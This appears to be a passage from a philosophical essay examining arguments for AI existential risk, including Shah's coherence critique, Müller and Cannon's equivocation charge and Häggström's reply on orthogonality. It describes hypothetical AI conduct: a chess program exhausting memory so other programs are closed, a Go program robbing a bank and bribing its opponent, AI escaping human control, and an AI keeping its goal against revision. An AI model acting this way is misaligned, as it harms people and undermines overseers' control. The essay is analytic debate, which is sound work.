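The second line is now true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on the first. Stated in full, the first line is that AI will come to have goals of its own and achieve them in a wide range of environments. The usual evidence for it is that AI keeps getting better at mathematics, programming and exams. This is evidence of skill but not of having its own goals, because a system can use its skill for whatever goal a user supplies.

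Shah imagined a system that could predict how the world would change and how to intervene in it, but whose predictions didn't affect what it did. He thought it seemed intelligent. If someone objects that intelligence requires pursuing goals, Shah would reply that people may not want to build superintelligent AI, since other systems could be as useful without the same risks. Defining intelligence this way only renames the question of what people will build.

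Carlsmith avoids the problem by using "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly not better at achieving objectives. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini suggest "supercapability" as a better word, because what matters is how good a system is at tasks that help it gain power.

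"Advanced", "autonomous" and "rational" can each hide the premise that a system has long-range goals. To check, we can imagine a system that does every job as well as the AI in the argument but has no goals beyond the current job. If the writer wouldn't call that system advanced, the writer is using the word to include long-range goals, and the claim that advanced AI is coming needs evidence that AI will have them.

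### Inferring that AI will be safe

Any behaviour fits some utility function, but this doesn't show that AI won't have goals, and Shah rejects that inference. He wrote that he wasn't claiming the arguments for AI risk are wrong, only that they rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems. His post ends by suggesting that people could try to build AI without dangerous goals, but this is a proposal about what is possible, not a forecast.

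Suppose a reader is 95% confident that advanced AI will have long-range goals because she thinks a theorem proves it. Without the theorem, the evidence about markets and training would make her 40% confident. When she learns that the theorem doesn't prove it, she should drop to 40%. If she dropped to 5%, she would be treating the failure of one argument as evidence for the opposite conclusion. The triviality result gives no such evidence, because any system, harmless or dangerous, can be described equally well as maximizing some utility function.

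Even if AI lacked goals, it might not be safe. A commenter under Shah's post described how a chess program could come to shut down other programs without any goal about them. A program that examines many lines of play uses a lot of memory. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close a different program to free some up. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training could reinforce using up memory early in the game.

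The example is imaginary, but one commenter compared it to a real case in which a tic-tac-toe program evolved to make the board so large that its opponents crashed. Neither program needs to know that it is causing harm. Another commenter worried that readers of Shah's post would conclude that a powerful process is safe if it doesn't look like the kind they have learned to fear.

An argument that AI will be safe needs a bridging premise too. For example, the premise might be that developers will sell only systems that stop when their task ends, and that such systems can't do irreversible damage before then. Both claims need evidence, as do the premises of an argument that AI will be dangerous.

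### Charging equivocation when one reading serves

Someone who has learned to look for shifts in meaning may find them where there are none. Müller and Cannon accuse the standard argument for AI risk of equivocating on "intelligence". They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
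3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. They take the first to be about *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second to be about *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

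Müller and Cannon then try each reading in both premises. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks false, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a greater intellect of the same kind should be able to too. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Game-playing programs already outplay every human, but they threaten nobody because they can't step outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare them to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, whereas a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

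They argue that an AI able to consider actions outside the game would also be able to question its goal. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the standard picture, it can work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but it can't come to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

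Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system that is extremely good at finding means to its ends in a wide range of environments is the kind that could escape human control. It could also consider any thought that a human can without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go program might understand that killing everyone would cause a great deal of suffering, and still not care.

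Häggström also describes what might happen when such an AI reflects on its goal. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips asks whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its goal will usually lead to more, so it keeps it. He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might offer to maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if the first AI switched goals, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it found otherwise. The first AI would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

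This answers the charge of equivocation, because the argument can use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. The remaining dispute is whether reflection would change an AI's final goals. Häggström grants that it might if three contested claims in moral philosophy are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them would make it act on them. He is sceptical but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Bales and colleagues add that people have threatened large parts of humanity without undergoing the kind of self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

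A critic who charges an argument with equivocation has to show that it fails on every reading. The coherence argument fails on both of its readings, as section 1 showed. Müller and Cannon's case against the instrumental reading depends on their claim that an AI able to look beyond its task would also revise its goals, which Häggström disputes. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that the classical argument may be sound. They also say that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

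They have, however, identified a missing premise, that reflection won't reliably lead an AI to goals that are good for us, and a careful writer would add it. Neither side supplies another missing premise, that AI will have final goals. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence *can* go with any goals, which is compatible with AI that has no final goals. Bales and colleagues point out that the thesis matters only if it applies to the goals that future systems actually develop, and say that the assumption that AI will have goals of some kind may deserve further scrutiny.
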